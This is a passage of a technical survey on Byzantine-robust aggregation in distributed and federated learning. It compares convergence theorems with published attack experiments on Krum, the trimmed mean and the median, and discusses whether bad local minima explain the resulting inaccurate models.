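In a very wide network, the tangent kernel hardly changes near the random starting point, so the inequality holds throughout a ball around that point. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) calls this local version PL\* and argues that it holds across most, but not all, of the parameter space. It rules out bad stationary points only within the ball, and the same paper predicts several isolated local minima for networks with fewer parameters than data points.

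A perfect fit would also remove the error floor caused by heterogeneity. Every honest worker's gradient is zero at such a model, even if the workers' data differ. If the losses are never negative, smoothness gives $\lVert\nabla F_i(w)\rVert^2 \le 2LF_i(w)$. Together with PL, this bound implies the heterogeneity condition of Gaucher and colleagues with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = L/\mu - 1$. The aggregation error then shrinks with the gradient, and the honest workers' training loss goes to zero if $\kappa B^2 < 1$.

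Even for the best possible aggregation rule, that last requirement means the Byzantine fraction must be below $\mu/(L+\mu)$. If $L$ is 99 times $\mu$, fewer than one worker in a hundred may be Byzantine. With a larger fraction, this argument no longer proves that the aggregation error goes to zero, and a persistent error could carry the model out of the ball, because nothing pulls the model back along directions that leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. For a ball of radius 10, $L = 1$ and an error of 0.01 per round, this could take as few as 1,000 rounds.

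The theorems also require very wide networks. According to Islamov and colleagues, the weakest known width requirement grows like $N^{3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is about 15 million units in a layer. With 784 inputs per unit, the first layer alone would have more than 11 billion weights. Networks with a few hundred thousand parameters already handle MNIST well. Their losses may also be benign, but the theorems do not show this.

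### Underestimating the number of Byzantine workers

Under the PL condition, a bounded aggregation error implies a bounded loss, but whether the aggregation error is bounded depends on the aggregation rule. Most rules need an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers, which the server often has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the server prepares for $\hat f$ Byzantine workers but there are actually $f$.

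If $\hat f < f$, the loss can grow without limit even under PL. The proof uses the easiest objective imaginable. Every honest worker has the loss $w^2/2$, which is strongly convex, and there is no heterogeneity or noise. The server applies the trimmed mean with $\beta = \hat f$. If all $f$ Byzantine workers send very large numbers, $f - \hat f$ of these survive the trimming and enter the average. By sending larger values over time, the attacker achieves

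$$w_{t+1} \ge \frac{t\,(f-\hat f)}{m-2\hat f}.$$

With 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, and $\hat f = 3$, the one overlooked worker is enough to put the model at 10 or beyond after round 100, with a loss of at least 50. The proof does not depend on the rate of growth, and the attacker could do the same damage in a single round by sending a larger number.

Overestimating is safer but has a price. For any robust rule with $\hat f \ge f$, Chen and colleagues construct quadratic losses that satisfy PL and on which the excess loss, unless the model never moves at all, keeps returning to at least about

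$$\frac{G^2}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{\hat f}{m-f-\hat f}.$$

A suitable aggregation rule matches this floor up to a constant. With 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, the last factor is 0.5 for the correct estimate $\hat f = 4$ and 1.4 for $\hat f = 7$, so the overestimate nearly triples the floor.

They also trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean. The Byzantine workers sent random Gaussian vectors. Nobody has shown that this network satisfies PL, so the experiment illustrates the theorems but does not test them. The table gives test accuracy for data spread very unevenly or almost evenly over the workers.

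| $\hat f$ | No Byzantine workers, uneven data | No Byzantine workers, even data | Four Byzantine workers, uneven data | Four Byzantine workers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Raising $\hat f$ from three to four, the true number of Byzantine workers, turned a nearly useless model into a working one, even though the attack was only noise. Raising it further reduced accuracy only slightly with even data, but by 11 percentage points with uneven data. At $\hat f = 4$ with uneven data, the model was more accurate with four Byzantine workers than with none. A plausible reason is that the trimmed mean discarded mostly noise when Byzantine workers were present, but discarded the gradients of honest workers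 with unusual data when they were absent.

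## Experiments in which provably robust rules produced inaccurate models

The examples so far show that training can satisfy a convergence guarantee and still produce an inaccurate model, but not whether an attacker can cause this in a real training run. Early experiments gave little sign that one could, but researchers later produced inaccurate models by designing attacks specifically against the aggregation rules.

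### A mild attack

In the label-flipping test of Yin and colleagues, averaging lost 11 percentage points of accuracy, while the median and the trimmed mean lost about one. The setup closely matched the theory's assumptions. Yin and colleagues randomly split the MNIST images among 40 workers, so all workers drew from the same distribution. Each worker used all of its 1,500 images in every round, and the loss was convex. Theorem 5, the trimmed-mean bound for convex losses, therefore formally applies, but the bound is far too large to explain the result.

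The attack was not designed to beat the rules. A worker with flipped labels computes a correct gradient for the wrong task, and its vector does not depend on what the other workers send. Fang and colleagues later tried the same attack on logistic regression with 20 of 100 workers, four times the earlier share. The test error rose from 12 to 13 per cent with the trimmed mean and from 13 to 15 per cent with the median, but fell from 14 to 13 per cent with Krum. Random noise did no damage. A robustness guarantee covers the worst vectors Byzantine workers could send, so surviving fixed attacks like these is weak evidence that a rule meets it.

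### A large error in one coordinate

In 2018, El Mhamdi and colleagues looked for the most harmful vectors that Byzantine workers could send and concluded that "convergence is not enough". Their argument starts from a weakness of Euclidean distance in high dimensions. Two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ enormously in only one.

Suppose that two honest vectors typically differ by $\delta$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, so that the distance between them is $\delta\sqrt d$. The average of the honest vectors is less noisy than any one of them, and an honest vector differs from it by only about $\delta/\sqrt2$ per coordinate. Now add $\gamma$ to a single coordinate of that average. The squared distance from the altered vector to an honest one is about

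$$\gamma^2 + \tfrac12 d\,\delta^2 .$$

This is less than $d\,\delta^2$, the squared distance between two honest vectors, when $\gamma < \delta\sqrt{d/2}$. The altered vector is then closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, even though one of its coordinates may be wrong by $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the usual disagreement. This factor is about 200 for the network that El Mhamdi and colleagues trained on MNIST, which has about 80,000 parameters.

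Krum leaves even more room, because the Byzantine workers can all send the same vector. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector on its 28 nearest neighbours. For a Byzantine vector, 26 of these are identical copies at distance zero and only two are honest. Its score is lower than an honest vector's if

$$2\left(\gamma^2 + \tfrac12 d\,\delta^2\right) < 28\, d\,\delta^2 ,$$

which allows $\gamma$ to be about $1{,}000\,\delta$.

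Even the best possible rule would have to permit an error of similar length. With 27 of 57 workers Byzantine, the robustness constant $\kappa$ is at least 27/3 = 9, which corresponds to an error of about $600\,\delta$. The definition of robustness limits the length of this error but not how it is distributed over the coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent still works well when small errors are spread over all coordinates, but an error of the same length concentrated in one coordinate moves a single weight very far.

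(Rules that measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate have the opposite weakness. An attacker can shift every coordinate at once without increasing the distance.)

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Thirty honest workers computed gradients on random batches of 83 MNIST images, and 27 Byzantine workers sent the altered vector. The server used either Krum or the medoid, which is the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to the others. Under both rules, 50 rounds of attack left the network ineffective, and 950 further rounds without an attack did not repair it. The step size shrank by only 9 per cent over the whole run, so tiny steps do not explain why the network failed to recover.

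In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 18 of the 39 workers were Byzantine, and they attacked throughout the training of a convolutional network with about a million parameters. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33 per cent and the medoid had failed to produce a useful model.

A third rule, which averages the $m-f$ vectors that lie closest together, preserved the accuracy in both runs, but it has to search all subsets of that size. With 57 workers there are about $1.4\times10^{16}$ subsets, and checking a billion per second would take more than five months per round. El Mhamdi and colleagues could therefore test this rule only with 11 workers, five of them Byzantine, and they also used larger batches. When they raised the initial step size on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.5, this rule failed too.

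The step size also mattered on MNIST. With nine Byzantine workers among 39 and an initial step size of 1, Krum and the medoid still produced an ineffective model. With a step size of 0.2, they withstood the attack but learned too slowly to be useful, plausibly because a smaller step moves the attacked weight less far, so honest gradients can still pull it back. Krum's convergence theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, because its step-size conditions concern how fast the steps shrink over time, and both schedules satisfy them.

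According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, the rules converged, as proved, but to bad models. However, the proofs probably did not apply. The honest workers drew from one dataset, and the number of workers met Krum's requirement in every run. But with 27 of 57 workers Byzantine, Krum's theorem requires noise below 0.5 per cent of the gradient's norm, which is hardly possible with batches of 83 images. The theorem also requires a loss that is three times differentiable, and these networks used rectified linear units, which are not differentiable at zero. For the geometric median, El Mhamdi and colleagues note that nobody knows the angle for which it would be resilient in their sense.

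The paper also claims that a single Byzantine worker is enough to make any of these rules produce an ineffective model. The experiments do not test that claim, because the smallest share of Byzantine workers in them was nine in 39.

### Small errors in every coordinate

An attacker can also spread the error over all coordinates. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) report in *A Little Is Enough* that small changes to many parameters defeat the defences that existed then, even when all workers draw data from the same distribution. The Byzantine workers send the honest average, shifted in every coordinate by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation among honest workers. They do not need to see the honest vectors, since they can estimate the average and standard deviation from their own data.

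Byzantine workers can shift the coordinate-wise median without sending extreme values. Suppose that the honest values of some coordinate follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine. If all 20 send a value about $0.32\,\sigma$ above the honest average, the median rises to roughly the 50th lowest of the 80 honest values, which is also about $0.32\,\sigma$ too high. About three quarters of the honest values are further from the average than that, so a server that discarded the most unusual values would have to discard most of the honest ones before it reached the Byzantine ones.

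The same holds for whole vectors. Let $R$ be the typical distance between an honest vector and the true gradient. A vector shifted by $0.32\,\sigma$ in every coordinate is only about $0.32\,R$ from the honest average, so it looks more typical than the honest vectors do. Averaging 80 honest workers reduces the error to about $0.11\,R$, because their errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. The Byzantine shifts add up because they all point the same way, and the attacker can keep the same direction in every round.

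An attacker can shift the output further under some rules than others. The following values are for the same bell curves, with 20 Byzantine workers among 100.

| Rule | Largest shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.32\,R$ | The middle value moves up among the honest ones |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 20$ | $0.42\,R$ | The server drops the Byzantine values and the 20 lowest honest ones |
| Krum | $1.3\,R$ | Of a Byzantine vector's 78 neighbours, 19 are identical copies |

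If $R$ is more than about three times the norm of the true gradient, each of these shifts is longer than the gradient, and the attacker can make the step point in a direction that increases the loss. Smaller batches and more heterogeneous data both increase $R$.

### Attacks designed for each rule

Fang and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of attacks tailored to the rules. In each round, their attacker works out which way each parameter would move without an attack, then chooses the Byzantine messages to move the aggregate as far as possible in the opposite direction.

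The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and distributed the data unevenly. For MNIST, the workers were divided into ten groups, one per digit, and each image was sent to its own digit's group with probability 0.5. Every worker took one gradient step per round on a batch of 32 images. Training lasted 500 rounds for logistic regression and 2,000 for the neural networks, and the results are averages over 50 trials. The server was given the number of Byzantine workers and used it to configure Krum and the trimmed mean.

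The table gives the test error without an attack and with an attacker who knows the data and models of all workers. CH-MNIST has eight classes of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The breast-cancer data have two classes and describe cell nuclei by 30 features.

| Model and data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 14% → 80% | 12% → 52% | 13% → 29% |
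| Neural network, MNIST | 11% → 77% | 6% → 23% | 6% → 32% |
| Neural network, Fashion-MNIST | 16% → 91% | 10% → 28% | 9% → 29% |
| ResNet-20, CH-MNIST | 29% → 81% | 17% → 69% | 17% → 63% |
| Neural network, breast cancer | 3% → 17% | 2% → 15% | 3% → 18% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with Krum did no better than guessing. Fang and colleagues suggest that Krum is the weakest rule on the image data because it uses one worker's vector, whereas the other two rules combine many workers' values. This is consistent with the larger shift calculated for Krum above. By the same calculation, the median should be safer than the trimmed mean, but this holds in only two of the table's five rows.

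The direction of the aggregation error mattered as much as its size. Fang and colleagues also tested an attack that moves the aggregate as far as possible in any direction. Against logistic regression with the trimmed mean, this attack had no effect, leaving test error at 10 per cent, compared with 52 per cent under the directed attack. With the median, test error was 12 per cent under the undirected attack and 29 per cent under the directed one. Only Krum had high error under both, at 87 and 80 per cent respectively. The theorems bound the length of the aggregation error, but for two of the three rules a deviation chosen only for its length was harmless.

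Most of the non-convex theorems guarantee a small gradient only for some model produced during the run, which need not be the last, so training could have produced a good model and then lost it. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the MNIST experiment with the neural network and kept the model with the lowest test error in the whole run. The lowest error was 70 per cent with Krum, 18 per cent with the trimmed mean and 32 per cent with the median. The model with the smallest gradient in each run was therefore at least this inaccurate.

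The server might not have detected the attack. The training error kept falling until convergence even though the attack continued in every round, so a rule that restores an earlier model when the training error jumps would never have been triggered.

### The convex model suffered too

A provably robust rule can produce an inaccurate model even when the loss has no bad local minima. Logistic regression has none, but its accuracy on MNIST fell by 66 percentage points with Krum, 40 with the trimmed mean and 16 with the median. The neural network also lost 66 points with Krum, but lost 17 with the trimmed mean and 26 with the median. The two models had the same data and the same Byzantine workers, although the network trained for four times as many rounds.

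In the convex case, a classifier that misclassifies half of all digits presumably has a loss well above the minimum. By the bound for convex losses, its true gradient then cannot be small unless the model is very far from the best one. So the attack must have either held the model at a point where the gradient was large or kept it moving through such points. It may have done the same to the neural networks, so their high test error alone is not evidence that their gradients had become small.

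The attacks in the table above continued until the end of training. An attack that stops earlier gives better evidence about the role of non-convexity, because once the Byzantine workers send correct gradients, gradient descent with a suitable step size leads a convex model back towards the minimum. The MNIST network of El Mhamdi and colleagues did not recover in the 950 rounds after the attack stopped, which is harder to explain without some feature of a non-convex loss.

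### Are hidden constants to blame?

Fang and colleagues maintain that the theorems' rates still hold under their attacks, and they attribute the gap between the theorems and their experimental results to constant factors. The notation used for these rates does not distinguish $1/\sqrt n$ from $100/\sqrt n$, but a factor of 100 can decide whether a model is usable.

The logistic regression experiment has the same setup as the example for which we evaluated the convex theorems: 100 workers with 600 MNIST images each and 20 Byzantine workers. The constants and the factor $d$ made the trimmed-mean bound uninformative at this size, so it does not rule out a test error of 52 per cent.

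Constants in the error rates explain only part of the inaccuracy. Krum's theorem concerns only the gradient and gives no error rate, so it has no such constant. The rates for the median and the trimmed mean assume that workers use all their data in every round, and batches of 32 out of 600 images make the noise in each vector about four times as large. More importantly, the rates assume that all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

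Uneven data can give workers' gradient components opposite signs, as a calculation for logistic regression at $w = 0$ shows. The calculation ignores sampling noise and assumes that images not sent to their own digit's group are divided equally among the other nine. About half of the images in the group for digit 3 then show a 3, compared with 5.6 per cent in each other group. The partial derivative with respect to digit 3's constant term is 0.1 minus this share, so it is −0.4 for workers in that group and +0.044 for all others, and its average over all groups is zero.

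Suppose two workers in each group are Byzantine. If all 20 Byzantine workers report very high values, the trimmed mean discards those values and the 20 lowest, including the values from all eight honest workers in digit 3's group. The result is +0.044. If the Byzantine workers report very low values instead, the result is −0.015. The attacker can choose between high and low separately for each digit, and more data per worker does not narrow the range. Yin and colleagues' bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so it cannot cover this error, whatever its constant.

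### Damage without heterogeneity

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, provide evidence on how much data heterogeneity contributed. They applied Fang and colleagues' attack to a fully connected network on MNIST, again with 100 workers, 600 images each and 20 Byzantine workers, but all workers' data came from the same distribution. The attack reduced accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points with the trimmed mean and 1.7 with the median, but by 20.5 with Krum. The network and the optimizer also differed from those of Fang and colleagues, so heterogeneity may not account for the entire difference in results. But when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied only the heterogeneity, all the attacks they tested became more damaging as it increased.

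Severe damage does not require heterogeneity either. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr developed stronger attacks, in which the Byzantine workers again send the honest average plus a shift. The attacker fixes the direction of the shift in advance and searches for the greatest length it can have without the rule rejecting the vectors. The trimmed mean and the median discard no vector outright, so for these rules the attacker chooses the length that moves the output furthest from the honest average.

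The main test trained AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 1,200 rounds. Ten of the 50 workers were Byzantine, and each worker had 1,000 images from the same distribution. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost when the attacker knows all the honest gradients. The small-deviation attack is the one from *A Little Is Enough*.

| Rule | No attack | Loss under Fang and colleagues' attack | Loss under the small-deviation attack | Loss under the new tailored attack |
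|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 43.6 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 36.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack reduced Krum's accuracy to that of guessing and the other rules' accuracies to between 22 and 31 per cent. Controlling 5 per cent of the workers was enough against Krum. These accuracies are again for the best model of each run, not the last.

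Attacks were also effective when the attacker did not know the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack for this case, which keeps the Byzantine vector no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other, so a server cannot reject it by comparing these distances. The attack reduced accuracy by 41.6 points with the trimmed mean and 34.7 points with the median. A variant that limits the sum of the squared distances reduced accuracy with the median by 39.6 points.

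The damage depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, with data from one distribution, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 11.0 points for the trimmed mean and 4.4 for the median. The damage also depended on the direction of the shift. Against Krum on MNIST, a shift directly opposite to the honest average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while shifting every coordinate by the same amount, against the sign of the average in that coordinate, lowered it by 24.1 points.

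On a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, the small-deviation attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, from 62.1 per cent. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think that the small amount of noise acted as regularization. The attack may also have helped because the Byzantine vectors stayed close to the average of many honest gradients, which is less noisy than the single honest gradient Krum otherwise adopts. A rule's accuracy under one attack is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy under another.

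Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that convergence guarantees are insufficient to protect federated learning from such attacks. For non-convex losses, they call the guarantees "meaningless" because there are so many suboptimal local optima. They state that the model converged to one of these optima under all their attacks, but the accuracies do not establish this. The attacks never stopped, so a model could instead have settled where the Byzantine vectors cancelled a true gradient that was still large, as the logistic regression of Fang and colleagues probably did.

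### Which assumptions the experiments met

The theorems of Yin and colleagues assume that all workers draw their data from the same distribution and use all of it in every round. Their error bounds also assume a convex loss.

| Experiment | Convex loss | One distribution | All local data in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues, both networks | No | Yes | No |
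| Fang and colleagues, logistic regression | Yes | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, neural networks | No | No | No |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, AlexNet | No | Yes | No |

Only the mild label-flipping test on logistic regression met all three. Even there, the median theorems did not apply because their condition on the dimension failed. That condition also failed in the later experiments with the median.

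Krum's theorem covers random batches and non-convex losses, but only if the noise condition holds. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used batches of 250 images in their experiments. With ten Byzantine workers among 50, the condition would require the noise to be below about 5 per cent of the gradient's norm, and the noise is unlikely to have stayed that low for long.

The attacks show that the rules can fail badly under conditions that are normal in practice but that the theorems do not cover. The attacks therefore do not refute any of the theorems. A high test error in an experiment that satisfied every assumption of a convergence theorem and reached a small true gradient would be more direct evidence that convergence is not enough. These experiments measured the test error but did not establish how small the true gradient was.

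### Comparisons from 2026

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares a new rule with Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians and others. On MNIST with heterogeneous data, all the rules performed about equally well under four of the six attacks (random noise, flipped labels, small deviations and imitation of an honest worker). Under inner-product manipulation, which aims to make the aggregate point away from the true gradient, the new rule did much better than the trimmed mean and both medians. Accuracy also fell as the data became more heterogeneous.

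The paper therefore ranks each rule by its accuracy under whichever of the six attacks reduced it most, which is closer to what a robustness guarantee means than an average would be. Even this figure is only an upper limit on the rule's accuracy against a determined attacker, because a more damaging attack may exist. The researchers also had an interest in their own rule doing well.

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) shows that results under a weak attack can be misleading. It compares its own method with plain averaging, the geometric median and FoolsGold, which weights workers by their past updates. With 20 to 30 per cent of workers malicious, all three existing methods exceeded 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST. With 40 per cent malicious, accuracy fell to 92.9 per cent for averaging, about 94 per cent for FoolsGold and only about 88 per cent for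 the geometric median.

Plain averaging remained 98 per cent accurate with nearly a third of the workers malicious. Since a single Byzantine worker can control the average, the attack must have been far from the worst possible. The comparison omits Krum because it was so unstable that one wrong selection could bring the accuracy close to zero.

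## Whether bad local minima explain the high error

El Mhamdi and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr blame bad local minima for their inaccurate models. In their view, the gradient became small, as the theorems guarantee, but at an inaccurate model. This requires that the losses of large networks have bad local minima and that the attacks led training to one. Research on ordinary training gives some reason to doubt the first condition, and the attack experiments did not test the second.

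### Minima of similar quality

People who train a large network several times from different random starts usually get about the same accuracy each time. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain why. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is active. To analyse this sum, they assumed that

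1. the inputs on different paths are independent normal variables,
2. every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the input,
3. a small number $\Lambda$ of distinct weights, spread evenly over the network, would do nearly as well as the full set, and
4. the squares of these weights have a fixed sum.

The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already counted the stationary points of that energy. Let $H$ be the number of weight layers. For large $\Lambda$, the global minimum lies near $-\Lambda E_0$, and practically all local minima lie between it and $-\Lambda E_\infty$, where

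$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}}.$$

For $H = 3$, $E_\infty$ is about 1.633, and the formula for the number of stationary points gives an $E_0$ of about 1.657. The loss averages zero in this model, so a typical local minimum is at least 98.5 per cent as far below the average as the global minimum is. The number of minima worse than this shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

Real networks are far from meeting the first assumption. In a network with two hidden layers of 500 units and one output, each pixel feeds 250,000 paths, and the model replaces the pixel's single value with 250,000 independent ones. Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Choromanska et al. (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether anyone could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*,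 removed the restriction to ReLUs but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links to neural networks and uses spin glasses as a tractable setting for studying gradient descent.

The experiments in the 2014 paper do not depend on the assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. As the hidden layer grew from 25 to 500 units, test losses varied less and poor results became rare. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41, so at 500 units differences in training loss accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in test loss. But every network started from random parameters and trained without interference, so the results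 describe only the minima that honest training finds, and there may be others.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved a stronger result for deep linear networks, which have no activation function. With the squared loss, all their local minima are global. His extension to nonlinear networks also relies on the independence assumption. He showed that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddle points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For example, $F = \frac12(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$ has one at the origin, where the gradient and Hessian are zero but the loss is 1/2. This point would satisfy a second-order guarantee such as ByzantinePGD's, so an algorithm could meet the guarantee and still return a bad model, even if the network has no bad local minima.

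In *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, Soudry and Hoffer study networks with one hidden layer and a squared loss without the spin-glass assumptions. They prove that the volume of the regions containing suboptimal local minima shrinks exponentially toward zero as the number of examples grows. Training is therefore unlikely to reach these regions by chance, but the result does not rule out an attacker steering it there.

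### Traps in narrow networks

Bad local minima exist in some networks. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed datasets whose losses have strongly suboptimal ones. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured how often honest training reaches such minima. They used a "teacher" network with 17 ReLUs to generate the correct answers and trained a "student" network of the same kind to reproduce them. A student with 17 units can match the teacher exactly, so any remaining loss comes from the training.

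In many runs, some of the student's units ended pointing away from the teacher's units. The other units adjusted to offset the resulting error, which brought the gradient to zero and kept the reversed units from turning back. The table shows how many of 10,000 random starts ended with each number of reversed units, where zero means the student reached the global minimum.

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
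|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

With two extra units, nearly every run succeeded. In a second comparison by Huang and colleagues, gradient descent with 19 units succeeded in 77.5 per cent of runs when it trained only the hidden layer, and in 99.5 per cent when it also trained the output weights. Extra width therefore clearly helps, but exactly how much is uncertain.

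These results support a version of the bad-minimum explanation. The study uses the population loss, so a student stuck at a bad minimum also does badly on fresh data. Some bad minima with two or more reversed units survive in the wider networks. With 18 student units, about 22 per cent of random starts still led to one, compared with only about 0.4 per cent with 19. However, the study includes no attacker, and its data are random numbers labelled by a known teacher. Nobody knows how many units a teacher for MNIST or CIFAR-10 would need, so we cannot tell whether the attacked networks were wide or narrow relative to such a teacher.

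### Perfect training accuracy and high test error

A model can also generalize poorly at a global minimum of the training loss. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such models in two stages. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies with plain stochastic gradient descent, usually until it had memorized all the labels. They then trained it from those parameters on the original images with the correct labels.

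The experiments covered four architectures and four image datasets, with five runs for each setup. Almost all the networks eventually classified the training images perfectly, whether they started from random parameters or from parameters fitted to random labels. But with plain gradient descent, starting from the random-label fit reduced test accuracy by up to 40 per cent. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped images, and the weight penalty applies to the squared length of the parameter vector.

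| Second stage of training | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each technique alone repaired most of the damage, and all three together repaired it completely. Liu and colleagues argue that the techniques help training escape from the bad start, citing how far the parameters moved. They moved 0.2 times the length of the final parameter vector with plain gradient descent and 12.4 times with all three techniques. But moving 12.4 times the final length requires an initial vector at least 11.4 times as long as the final one, so much of the movement must have come from shrinking the weights.

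The NeurIPS meta-review of *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020) notes that the weight penalty may act partly like a change in the learning rate in networks with batch normalization, which rescales their internal signals. Shrinking the weights of a normalized layer leaves its output unchanged but makes each later step larger relative to the weights, so the penalty may have helped partly by producing larger steps.

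Liu and colleagues' finding does not conflict with that of Choromanska and colleagues, because minima can have nearly the same training loss and very different test errors. The experiment is only indirect evidence about Byzantine attacks, though. In its first stage every gradient came from random labels, whereas Byzantine workers are a minority and can shift each step only by the aggregation error. The server can also use the techniques that repaired the damage in the experiment.

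### How an attacker could reach a rare region

Suppose a bad region lies in one particular direction from the current model. A random step of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions moves the model only about $r/\sqrt d$ in that direction, and $T$ independent steps move it about $r\sqrt{T/d}$, because they partly cancel. An attacker who adds an error of length $r$ in that direction every round moves the model by $rT$ over $T$ rounds, which is $\sqrt{Td}$ times as far. For the MNIST network of El Mhamdi and colleagues, with about 80,000 parameters and 50 rounds of attack, this factor is about 2,000. An attacker may therefore be able to reach a region that honest training would almost never find by chance, unless the honest gradient opposes the attack too strongly.

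The attacker also has to know which direction leads to a bad minimum. *Truth or Backpropaganda* (2019) describes one way to construct a suboptimal minimum. If the biases are so large that every ReLU is active on every training example, the network behaves like a linear model near that point, and the best linear model is a local minimum of the network's loss. The researchers easily found suboptimal minima of this general kind for a range of classifiers, although standard training seldom finds them. On MNIST, such a minimum would not be very damaging. With the trimmed mean and no attack, Fang and colleagues measured a test error of 12 per cent for logistic regression and 6 per cent for a neural network. An attacker who reduced the network to a linear model would add about six percentage points to the error, whereas Fang and colleagues' attack added 17.

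Switching units off does more harm. If no unit in a hidden layer is active on any training example, the network gives the same output for all of them, and the gradient for the weights leading into that layer is zero. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent cannot escape regions where a ReLU network's output is constant in this way. Training can also get stuck when only some of the examples activate no unit. For any linearly separable dataset, *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs a local minimum at which at least half of the examples activate no unit, so the network learns nothing from them. It also gives an example where a small network probably ends in a local minimum and a sufficiently large one probably reaches a global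 minimum.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

High test error after an attack has at least four possible explanations, each with a different combination of gradient norm, training loss and response to further honest training.

| Explanation | Norm of the true gradient | Training loss | Further honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad local minimum or flat region | Near zero | High | Brings hardly any improvement |
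| Gradient never became small | Large | High | Reduces the loss, usually at once |
| Poor generalization | Near zero | Low | Leaves the test error high unless the training method changes |
| Training stopped too early | Not yet near zero | Still falling at the end | Continues to reduce the loss and the test error |

The gradient in the first column of measurements is the one on all the honest workers' data. The server's aggregate can't replace it, because Byzantine workers can cancel a true gradient of norm up to $\Delta$. Yin and colleagues call the points where this happens "fake local minima". The gradient's norm also needs to be compared with the norm in an unattacked run, because no single threshold for "near zero" suits every network. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it changes the gradient but not the network's output.

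Training loss alone cannot distinguish between the explanations either. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) makes this point about poisoned training data and recommends tracking the norm and direction of the gradients throughout training. This takes little compute in a simulation, because the researcher holds all the data and can compute the true gradient every few hundred rounds.

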